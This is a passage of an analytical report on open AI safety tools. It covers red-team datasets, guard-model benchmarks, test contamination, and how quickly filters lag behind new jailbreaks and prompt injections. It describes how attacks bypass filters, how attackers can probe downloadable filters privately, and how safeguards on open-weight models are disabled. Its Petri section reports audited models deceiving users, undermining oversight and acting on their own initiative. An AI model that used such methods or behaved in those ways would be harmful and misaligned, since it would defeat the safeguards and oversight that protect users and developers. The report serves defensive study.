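| Attacks collected | March and April 2025 | Probably mid-2025 | Probably late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 947 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 194,331 | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 10,935 | 8,648 |
| Attacks in the benchmark | 4,700 | 210 | 2,679 |
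| What the public gets | Test cases promised, but with a private leaderboard | Attacks, without the strongest | Test software and 95 attacks |

The two approximate dates are based on the models in each contest. If they are right, each dataset was already several months old when its paper came out.

### Who gets the strongest attacks

Lakera removed the most effective attacks from the public version of its dataset, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training on the test. On a scale of attack strength from 0 to 1, the public attacks average 0.18 and the 210 in the benchmark average 0.56. A company whose agent resists most of the public attacks has therefore learned little about how well it would withstand a skilled attacker.

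The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receive all of Gray Swan's data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Partner laboratories receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Everyone else can download the test software, which contains no attacks, and a separate set of 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model, about 1% of the successful attacks. All 95 failed against every closed model. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements.

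Those 95 attacks are safe to publish for the same reason that they are of limited use. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 benchmark attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So the attacks that work on the best-defended model are also a serious threat to weaker models, whose developers are the least likely to receive them.

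The contest tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, but Dziemian and colleagues name none of these companies as partners. Unless Gray Swan has contacted Moonshot separately, OpenAI and Anthropic may have a fuller record of successful attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K2 than Moonshot does.

Outside developers still get some help. Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark on request, which would give a small laboratory a score without revealing the attacks. Lakera went further. Bazinska and colleagues wrote that they were privately contacting every affected model provider before releasing the data, so that each could fix its model first. One of the seven models in the game came from Mistral, which isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

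### Turning a dataset into protection

The simplest use of a red-team dataset is as a test. Suppose a travel company trains an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. It runs HarmBench before and after the training, and the attack success rate rises from 10% to 30%. The company now knows that the training weakened the model's refusals, and can fix this before launch.

The measured success rate of attacks depends on the judge, though. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. The original Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. If half of all attacks really succeeded, the success rate measured with it would be only about 24% (0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.09). An ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, given careful instructions, missed just 5.5% of the harmful cases.

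Developers can test guard models in the same way. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports results on attacks from an earlier version of Lakera's game. The share of attacks caught ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the guard model. A filter that flags everything would also score 100%, so a fair test needs harmless items too, like those in JailbreakBench.

The same data can train a guard model, as Meta did when it trained Llama Guard on its labelled examples. NVIDIA started from the same Llama 3.1 model that Meta used for Llama Guard 3, trained only a small part of it on Aegis, and got better average results than Llama Guard 3. This takes much less computing power than retraining the whole model, so a start-up could do the same.

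Refusal training changes the main model instead of adding a filter. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a good refusal. WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every request that sounds alarming. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, models became steadily safer as they trained on more data, and the most robust ones had trained on both plain and disguised requests.

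A model trained on a fixed list of attacks learns to resist only those attacks and similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues tried to overcome this limit by having a program generate new attacks throughout training. The resulting model had the best resistance recorded up to then against one well-known automated attack. This approach needs more computing power but relies less on somebody else's collection of attacks.

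Researchers still rely on the old collections. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (October 2026) uses 2,000 harmful training prompts from nine public datasets, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The training set for *TAP* (November 2026) combines 855 prompts from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the older AdvBench with about 2,000 paraphrases by a small Llama model. Paraphrasing varies the wording but adds no new kinds of harm, so a safeguard built in late 2026 can still depend on ideas about harm from 2023 and early 2024.

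### When test items leak into training

A model's score on a dataset it has trained on is weak evidence of how it will handle anything else. Contamination happens when published test items enter a model's training data and inflate its later scores. Developers can cause it by accident, because they train models on vast amounts of web text, which can include these datasets since they are on public websites.

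A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model refuses a share s of the harmful requests it has never seen, a share c of the test items leaked into its training data, and it refuses all of those. Its measured score is

measured score = c + (1 − c) × s

If 40% of the items leaked and the model refuses all of those but only 70% of new requests, it scores 82%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) proposes also reporting an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong and would be 42% here. The true rate lies between the two scores, and a developer that can identify the leaked items can calculate it by leaving them out (0.42 ÷ 0.6 = 70%).

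*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by deliberately leaking tests into a model's training data. A small Qwen model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science tests. A second copy, trained on fewer clean examples plus three copies of the tests, averaged 53.3%. The score rose from 22% to 40% on one mathematics competition but didn't change on another.

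Benchmark leakage now affects the models that outside developers build on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four public base models a few items from each of 20 benchmarks and asked them to continue. Some of the models wrote out complete test items, with the answers, that were not in the input. A start-up that adapts one of these models inherits the leak and has no list of what the model was trained on.

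Safety tests have the same weakness, although the evidence is less direct. *Gate AI* (2026) argues that well-known prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of every modern detector built on a public model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guard models did much worse on newly written prompts, but calls contamination only a possible cause.

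*GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on JailbreakBench's behaviours, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the zero may mean that JailbreakBench measured a different skill. Its behaviours are plain requests for harmful content, which a detector that looks for injected instructions would not necessarily flag.

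Rules against training on test items are easy to break. HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for tuning and asks developers not to train on the other 410, which form the official test. The *TAP* training set contains 256 HarmBench behaviours and the harm-monitor training set contains 135, so each must include some of those 410. Both groups tested on other items and checked for near-copies. In *TAP*, 78.5% of the test prompts had no close match in the training set by a standard measure of similarity, but the paper acknowledges that training on the rest of HarmBench may still have helped. These precautions make the papers' results more believable, but the models' scores on the official HarmBench test wouldn't be meaningful.

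The harm of contamination is that the developer overestimates how well its model is protected against new attacks. It doesn't make the model less safe, since a model that has memorised a known attack may well resist it, which is the purpose of refusal training. Hidden prompts like AILuminate's reduce the risk of overestimating protection, as do contests that collect new attacks each time. Gray Swan intends to update its agent benchmark every quarter.

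### Knowledge too dangerous to post

Keeping red-team data secret also protects against misuse. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues set out the arguments for and against releasing Anthropic's red-team conversations. Other developers could use the data to build classifiers and learn about failures sooner, but someone could also use it to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in systems already in use. Anthropic released the conversations after removing the personal information that an automated search had found.

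That decision is harder for knowledge about weapons. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) as a public set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons, but WMDP's makers filtered out sensitive material before publishing it, which is why the name includes the word "proxy". A high score suggests that a model may also have dangerous knowledge, but it isn't direct proof.

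HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing while leaving its dangerous knowledge in place. WMDP measures that knowledge. Developers therefore also use it to test unlearning, which is training intended to remove dangerous knowledge while preserving the rest. Unlearning requires a forget corpus, a set of texts that contain the knowledge to be removed.

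A forget corpus, the collection of papers whose content a model is meant to forget, is risky to publish because it gathers the most worrying papers in one place. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) point out that a biology model's capabilities, including those of biosecurity concern, are closely tied to its training data. Someone could therefore use the corpus to teach a model the same content.

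The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, share WMDP's biology corpus only on request. On SecureBio's form, applicants give their name, email address and institutions, and the names and institutions of all collaborators who may see the data. They must agree not to pass it on without permission. SecureBio asks applicants to write if the data hasn't arrived within 24 hours, which suggests a fairly light check. A small laboratory with a plausible reason could probably get the corpus, and SecureBio would know who had it.

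Some biosecurity researchers want more data handled this way. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data for anonymous download (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Some developers have chosen to leave virology data out of their training. According to Pannu, they have had to guess which data is dangerous because no expert-backed guidance exists. Leaving the data out also has limited effect while it remains online, since someone else can later add it to an open-weight model.

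SecureBio keeps the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test private. The test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a complicated laboratory procedure, a practical skill that people usually learn by working in a lab. SecureBio developed the 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Experts with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in spring 2025, scored 43.8%, according to SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test*.

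The research group Epoch AI lists the test among the three most common publicly described tests in AI companies' biological risk assessments. An outside developer has to ask SecureBio for the dataset before it can run the test on its own model, but it can still learn something from the published scores. o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their expertise, which gave any laboratory training a similarly capable model good reason to expect the same ability. The scores don't show which procedures a model can help with, so they are of little use for writing a filter.

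For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum withholds its own evaluation datasets on dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests. Public datasets can include plain requests for help with weapons, and a guard model can learn to recognise these requests. The datasets are much less likely to include innocent-looking questions that only an expert would recognise as steps in a dangerous project.

### Shared tests of deception and other misconduct

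Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how a model behaves when nobody is trying to extract forbidden content from it. It looks for behaviour such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. Fixed prompts aren't well suited to this, because misconduct may appear only after a long series of messages and actions. Petri therefore uses AI agents to create the test situations.

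An audit begins with a seed, a short, plain-language description of a situation to explore. A seed might read, "The model manages a company's accounts and discovers that it made a costly mistake last month. See whether it tells its employer."

1. A model called the auditor plays the employer and writes the opening messages.
2. The auditor invents tools for the model under test, such as an email account or a payment system, and makes up the results when the model uses them.
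3. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something different.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other misconduct.
5. The developer reads the worst transcripts and decides whether the problem is real.

Anthropic launched Petri with 111 seeds and tried them on 14 frontier models. The audits found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with harmful requests, and models reporting supposed wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every new Claude model, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

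The seeds give an outside developer a list of situations that a frontier developer considers worrying, and the audit shows how the outside developer's own model behaves in them. A small laboratory can also write seeds for its own product. It has to pay for the auditor and the judge as well as the model under test, and someone has to check the judge's verdicts.

Petri has had more updates than most of the open safety tools. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released on January 22, added 70 seeds, including some about collusion between several AI agents. It also included changes meant to make the simulated situations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use. In May, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, which released version 3.0 at the same time, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test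 tool to Meridian Labs*. Unlike Llama Guard, Petri no longer depends on one AI company's plans. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists more than 170 seeds and describes the tool as a collaboration with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute.

Petri runs on Inspect, the institute's free software for testing AI models, according to The Decoder. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model, and a method of scoring the answers. Inspect contains no information about threats, but it is useful because researchers can publish new tests in a form that other people can run on their own models straight away. Lakera released b³ this way, for instance, so developers that already use Inspect don't have to build the 30 snapshots themselves and can find weaknesses sooner.

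Petri's public seeds could leak into training data like any other test. This probably matters less than it does for a fixed list of questions, because the auditor writes a new conversation each time and a memorised answer may not fit. A bigger problem is that the auditor invents the setting of each audit. The seeds about collusion came out more than three months before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another. Using those seeds would have given a developer a reason to look for cooperation between its agents. But OpenAI's agents were working on real systems, and a simulated conversation might not have led them to leave notes.

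## How quickly do open safeguards fall behind new attacks?

Open safeguards learn mostly from attacks that somebody has already published, so they are always some way behind the newest ones. The delay between the discovery of an attack and working protection in an outside developer's product has three parts:

total delay = discovery to publication + publication to a tool that covers the attack + release of that tool to adoption

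Whoever finds an attack decides when to publish it, the safety tool's maker decides when to release a new version, and the developer outside the frontier decides when to install it. Llama Guard's releases came two to seven months apart until they stopped in April 2025.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds a new type of jailbreak on February 2, 2026, and tells other frontier developers the same day. The dates below are invented, but none of the steps is unusually slow.

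| Date | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | The engineer finds the jailbreak and sends a private message | 0 |
| February 16 | A company that received the message finishes updating its filter | 14 |
| May 4 | The engineer's employer publishes a paper about the jailbreak | 91 |
| August 3 | The maker of an open guard model releases a version trained on it | 182 |
| September 14 | An outside developer switches to the new version | 224 |

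The private message gives its recipient a 210-day lead. The outside developer's worst period is probably the 133 days after May 4, when attackers can read the paper and the old filter is still running.

A developer with the skills to retrain its own filter can respond faster. If it started on the day the paper came out and also took two weeks, it would finish on May 18, after 105 days. That would cut the delay by more than half without any private channel. The remaining 91 days passed before the paper came out, so shortening them depends on the finder.

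The first part of the timeline is sometimes close to zero, because people post many jailbreaks on public forums as soon as they find them. A private message about one of those jailbreaks gives almost no head start. The timeline also optimistically assumes that the open tool eventually covers the attack.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

In November 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. All ten models did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which did best on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B fell only 6.5 percentage points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, which is within the margin of error for so few new prompts.

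These figures measure accuracy, which also counts correct decisions about harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. A filter that lets almost everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both.

The study's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught. The ranges for the new prompts account for every possible result on the ten harmless ones.

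| Guard model | Fall in accuracy, in points | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its higher accuracy on the public set came from the harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard and the larger Granite model, however, caught a smaller share of the harmful prompts outside the public set than in it.

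The study names contamination as a possible cause of the gap, but the new prompts were also harder. They were written to get past filters, with the harmful purpose hidden behind a plausible context, while JailbreakBench's requests are plain. On average, the ten models missed 87% of the new prompts in the largest business-themed group, compared with 8% to 24% in JailbreakBench's categories. A model that had seen neither set would probably show a large gap too.

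Labelling may account for some of Qwen3Guard's fall. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but a guard model follows its own list of hazards, which may allow prompts they thought it should block. At least one published example reads like an ordinary business query. Harder prompts probably explain much of the fall, but the study can't show how much is due to contamination.

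Granite Guardian 3.2-5B isn't an obvious choice either, despite its steady results. It misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and some of those answers contained the harmful content it should have blocked.

The study's public set included about 400 old jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. The guard models missed 46% of them on average, even after two years of publicity.

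That figure is probably too high, though. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined JailbreakHub, which appears to be the collection these prompts came from. Among 2,674 distinct prompts, it found 866 general-purpose jailbreaks with no harmful request attached and only 72 prompts that contained both a jailbreak and a harmful request. A filter that looks for harmful subject matter has little to detect in a jailbreak without a request.

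### The same request in disguise

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment, which kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the disguise. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset. When the same prompts were disguised with three different kinds of jailbreak, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of them. With 100 prompts in each group, chance could shift any of these figures by six to ten points, too little to explain the falls.

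Yang and colleagues call these attacks "unseen" because they believe Llama Guard hadn't been trained on them. All three came from published papers and were not new. Slow releases are therefore only part of the problem, since a guard model can also be released without covering an attack that was already public.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger test, which ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and a 2024 version of Llama Guard on about 105,000 prompts.

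| Type of prompt | Llama Guard flagged | Prompt Guard 2 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Prompt injections hidden in other material | 27.4% | 37.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 3.0% | 0.4% |

Llama Guard was excellent at the task Meta trained it for but poor at the others. Its 28.9% is not far from the 21–22% it caught in the ten-model study's public set, where most harmful prompts were jailbreaks.

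Fomin also found another reason, besides contamination, that filters do worse on unfamiliar prompts. He used 18 public datasets to train simple classifiers to recognise attacks from a language model's internal activity. Researchers usually test such a classifier on prompts held back from the datasets it was trained on. Fomin also ran a stricter test, training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

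The results measure the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. On a Llama model, that chance was 99.6% in the usual test and 91.2% in the stricter one. Across four language models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Leaked test items are an unlikely explanation, because Fomin controlled what the classifiers trained on. He found that a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Prompts from one source tend to share a format and style, so a filter can learn to recognise the source instead of the attack. Such a filter does badly on prompts from other sources, even if it hasn't memorised any test items. None of the seven standard corrections Fomin tried closed the gap.

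### Attacks over several messages

Filters differ greatly in which attacks they miss. The survey paper *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 filter set-ups against nine attacks on a small Llama 3 model. The table shows the share of attacks that three of the filters let through when they checked the user's messages. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard are the original versions, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

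| Attack | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks people had posted online | 56% | 0% | 1% |
| A fixed set of multi-message attacks | 97% | 99.5% | 74% |
| A multi-message attack that adapts to the replies | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 70% | 60% | 28% |

Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak of the familiar type but almost none of the multi-message attacks. A developer that tested it only on the familiar type would think the filter was perfect.

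The adaptive attack succeeded 91% of the time with no filter and between 85% and 97% of the time with 12 of the 13 filters. The remaining filter cut the success rate to 64% by examining the main model's internal calculations, which a developer can do with an open-weight model but not with one it rents from another company. That filter also wrongly flagged about 8% of ordinary requests.

These results don't show that attacks get through because they are recent. The adaptive attack changes its approach after each reply, so it would probably have been hard to stop whenever it appeared. Also, none of the tests described so far included Llama Guard 4, the current version, which may do better.

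### Nine months without an update

Piet and colleagues measured the effect of time directly. They collected 3,900 dated jailbreak prompts and 19,650 dated harmless ones from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues used the changing votes to estimate which jailbreaks people were likely to use each day.

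A detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, or about 0.6 percentage points a month. It still caught more than 94% of the jailbreaks at the end, although the relative increase in misses was large. At the same pace, the 224-day delay in the invented timeline would raise the miss rate to about 4.5%.

This fall is much smaller than those in the other experiments because most of the later jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. The JailbreakChat data contained only 76 distinct jailbreaks, which Piet and colleagues combined with different harmful requests. When they tried two kinds of automated attack that weren't in the data, even a detector they had updated every week caught only 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers for one kind and 14% for the other.

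New variants of known attacks gradually make an outdated filter less effective, and updating it some months late lowers its performance by a few points. A new kind of attack can get past the filter almost completely on the first day, so a private warning is much more useful here than against a new variant.

The decline may be faster in 2026 than Piet and colleagues found. They studied single messages written by people and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Attackers now also have much better AI models to help them produce new attacks.

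### The value of regular updates

Piet and colleagues found a way to stop the slow decline without paying people to label new prompts. Each week, they had their detector label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. With every detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the updated detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Human labels for every prompt would have given the same result, and retraining once a month worked as well as once a week.

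The method depends on a good initial training set. When that set covered only a week, the updated detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% that an unchanged detector caught, because the new labels repeated the detector's early mistakes.

It also can't discover a new kind of attack, because a detector that misses an attack labels it harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks at what a prompt does. When the main model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the user's prompt with ten others, one at a time, and checks whether the model answers those too. If it answers several different types, the rest of the prompt is probably a jailbreak. This caught 51% and 79% of the two unfamiliar attacks that had produced harmful answers. It was less accurate on the familiar ones, so the researchers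 suggest using it to alert people to possible new threats.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) proposes an alarm that monitors the main model's internal representations of incoming attacks and signals when they have changed enough that the filter needs attention. It doesn't require knowing whether any attack succeeded. A small company could use the alarm to decide when to spend money on an update, although the paper doesn't compare it directly with the methods in *JailbreaksOverTime*.

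### Learning from a single example

Once someone has an example of a new attack, an update can restore protection quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three main models, including GPT-4o, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter.

1. They gave the defender one successful example of each kind of jailbreak.
2. Another language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each example, with different harmful requests.
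3. They retrained Llama Guard 2 on the variations, together with harmless prompts.
4. They tested it on new attacks of the same kinds, and on altered versions meant to imitate an attacker who adapts.

The retrained filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. It blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Most of the benefit came from the variations. Retraining on the single examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both groups of attacks, and adding the variations lowered that to about 1.3%.

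These 2024 results cover a small set of known attacks, but they show how much a short warning could help. One working example of an attack is short enough to email, and an outside developer could download both the filter and the model that wrote the variations.

Yang and colleagues updated filters one prompt at a time against ten kinds of jailbreak, and measured progress on 50 held-out prompts of each kind. Llama Guard typically reached its best result after four updates, though the hardest attack took 44. Their own filter, AdaptiveGuard, typically needed two updates and never more than 38. In a separate run, they trained one copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten attacks in turn, and it blocked every test prompt.

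AdaptiveGuard also needs little compute. It has 137 million parameters, and its initial training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The researchers developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service assistant, so they had the needs of an ordinary developer outside the frontier in mind.

These tests were easier than real use in one respect. All the prompts for a given attack had the same disguise, and the harmless prompts used to check for side effects were in plain language. A filter could have learned to block anything in an unusual format, including harmless messages. A company that copies the method should test it on harmless prompts in the same formats before turning on the update.

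Light retraining also worked in an earlier experiment by the same team. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on jailbreak prompts made with ten attack methods. Llama Guard blocked 57.65% of them at first and 91.67% after the team trained an add-on equal to 0.05% of the filter's parameters.

Retraining requires examples and some engineering skill. A developer with a policy-reading classifier can instead add a rule within minutes, but this helps mainly with new kinds of harm requested in plain wording. Developers can also switch to a newer main model. *SoK* (2026), a different survey from the one by Wang and colleagues, tested models of different ages with more than 48,000 attack attempts. Newer models generally resisted better than older ones, even when the researchers had trained the older ones on HarmBench, the public collection of harmful requests. A company whose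 guard model no longer gets updates may therefore gain more protection by replacing its main model than by waiting for a new filter.

### When a fast update is too late

Peng and colleagues point out that a quick response works best when each failure does limited damage. If a jailbreak produces scam letters, the developer can notice the first hundred, retrain the filter and stop the next million. But updating the filter the next morning doesn't undo the harm from a single answer that gave somebody the missing step in making a weapon.

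The response also depends on someone noticing the attack. Large companies see many more conversations than a start-up and can pay people to report flaws. In the invented timeline, the outside developer needed two weeks to update its filter, but it had no example of the attack until May.

### Do closed safeguards decline as well?

All of this would happen to a closed filter too if its owner didn't update it. To find out whether openness itself causes the lag, researchers would have to test an open and a closed filter on the same old and new attacks and compare the two falls:

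effect of openness = fall of the open filter − fall of the closed filter

Such comparisons are rare. The ten-model study left out commercial services because their terms restrict this kind of testing.

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang and colleagues tested an open safeguard, Llama Guard, and a closed one, OpenAI's moderation service, on harmful prompts with and without a jailbreak. With the jailbreak, the share of prompts blocked fell by 24% for Llama Guard and by as much as 37% across the two. The closed filter therefore lost at least as much as the open one, and there is no sign in this experiment that openness made the drop worse. The result may not hold for the strongest closed safeguards, because OpenAI's moderation service is a general filter for harmful content and the company uses other systems against the most dangerous misuse.

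Those stronger safeguards have held up well in recent tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the August paper behind FAR.AI's ranking of frontier models, found no universal jailbreaks in the latest Claude and GPT models, or in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse.

This could mean that the safeguards on the earlier models hadn't declined, or that the models had newer protection than at release, since a company can change the filters around an old model on its own servers at any time. The other two frontier models in the test did have universal jailbreaks, so keeping a safeguard closed doesn't make it strong. The differences between frontier companies are also large enough to hide any effect of openness.

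The evidence points more strongly to missing updates. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the detector that declined and the one that didn't began as the same model with the same training and differed only in retraining. Llama Guard 2 was equally available for download before and after Peng and colleagues updated it. An open filter with an active maintainer might keep up with variants of known attacks about as well as a closed one.

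Openness could still cause harm that these experiments didn't measure. An attacker can download an open filter and privately try thousands of prompts against it until one gets through. Doing this to a closed service would risk a ban and might reveal the attack to the service's owner. *JailbreaksOverTime* assumed attackers who didn't do this, and *AdaptiveGuard* and *DecipherGuard* used standard disguises that weren't tailored to Llama Guard. Against an attacker who prepares this way, an open filter may be weaker than its published results suggest, even on the day of its release.

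## Do developers outside the frontier use these tools?

Some laboratories that train open-weight models clearly use open safety tools. They test their models on public red-team datasets, and Alibaba and Mistral have released guard models of their own. There is much less evidence about companies that build products on these models. Private users, who run a model on their own computers, have little reason to install a filter.

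### Hosted services and downloaded copies

DeepSeek runs its R1 model behind a filter on its own service but releases the model without one. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the service checks each user's message against a list of keywords linked to risky subjects. If a message matches, the service sends the conversation and 11 written safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and withdraws the answer if DeepSeek-V3 finds a violation. In effect, DeepSeek uses a general-purpose model as a classifier that reads a written policy.

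DeepSeek measured the filter's effect with 1,120 sensitive questions in Chinese and English, first on their own and then combined with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

| System | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, jailbreak | Refusals, plain | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
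| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |

The filter removed about 95% of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks. It also made the service refuse more than a quarter of the plain questions, including some it could have answered carefully instead.

A company that downloads R1 gets the performance in the top row unless it adds a filter. DeepSeek recommends adding one and published the complete instructions it gives DeepSeek-V3, which companies can copy and edit.

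A private user can leave the filter out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. They note that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to switch off their safeguards. In a pilot test described by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails in models modified this way.

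Laboratories can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which is harder for a user to undo than a filter. Casper and colleagues cite a method that needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Results have been mixed and seem to depend on the subject and on how carefully a laboratory selects what to remove.

### What laboratories report

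DeepSeek reported R1's scores on six public benchmarks, including HarmBench and Anthropic's 2022 red-team conversations. It ran two of the six itself and took the other scores from HELM, an independent testing platform. R1 did worst on HarmBench, where 35% of its answers were safe without the filter and 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributes the low score mainly to copyright, since R1 readily wrote out song lyrics. The tests relied on dated knowledge of threats, as HarmBench was already 14 months old when DeepSeek collected the HELM scores in April 2025.

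Other laboratories have used far more tests. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, describes safety tests on 72 datasets, with 200 items from each. The model scored above 95% in most categories. The datasets probably overlap a good deal.

The developers of the Korean model A.X K2 wrote their own test. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of 224 Korean prompts, 78% of which are conversations that build towards a harmful goal over several messages, which AILuminate doesn't cover. Attacks on A.X K2 succeeded 12.1% of the time with reasoning off and 33.9% with it on. In the same order, the rates were 21.9% and 21.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and 66.1% and 40.6% for GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A.X K2 had an advantage on a test written by its own developers, but they had no reason to exaggerate how much worse it did than Qwen3.5 with reasoning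 on.

Z.ai reported no test results for safeguards or for attacks on agents when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai may still have run such tests, since a laboratory may keep its results private, especially if they are bad.

A broader survey has the same limitation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The documentation included safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the models and an acceptable-use policy for 21.2%, and it mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for just over half. But these figures come from counting keywords, and the safety sections often contained only a general warning that the model might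 produce harmful content, without describing a test or a known failure. A developer's score in the survey therefore doesn't show whether it ran any of the benchmarks in this field.

### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is the most substantial safety tool from a laboratory outside the Frontier Model Forum. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. One classifies a complete prompt or reply, as Llama Guard does. The other checks each token of a reply as the main model generates it, so a service can stop a harmful answer before it is finished.

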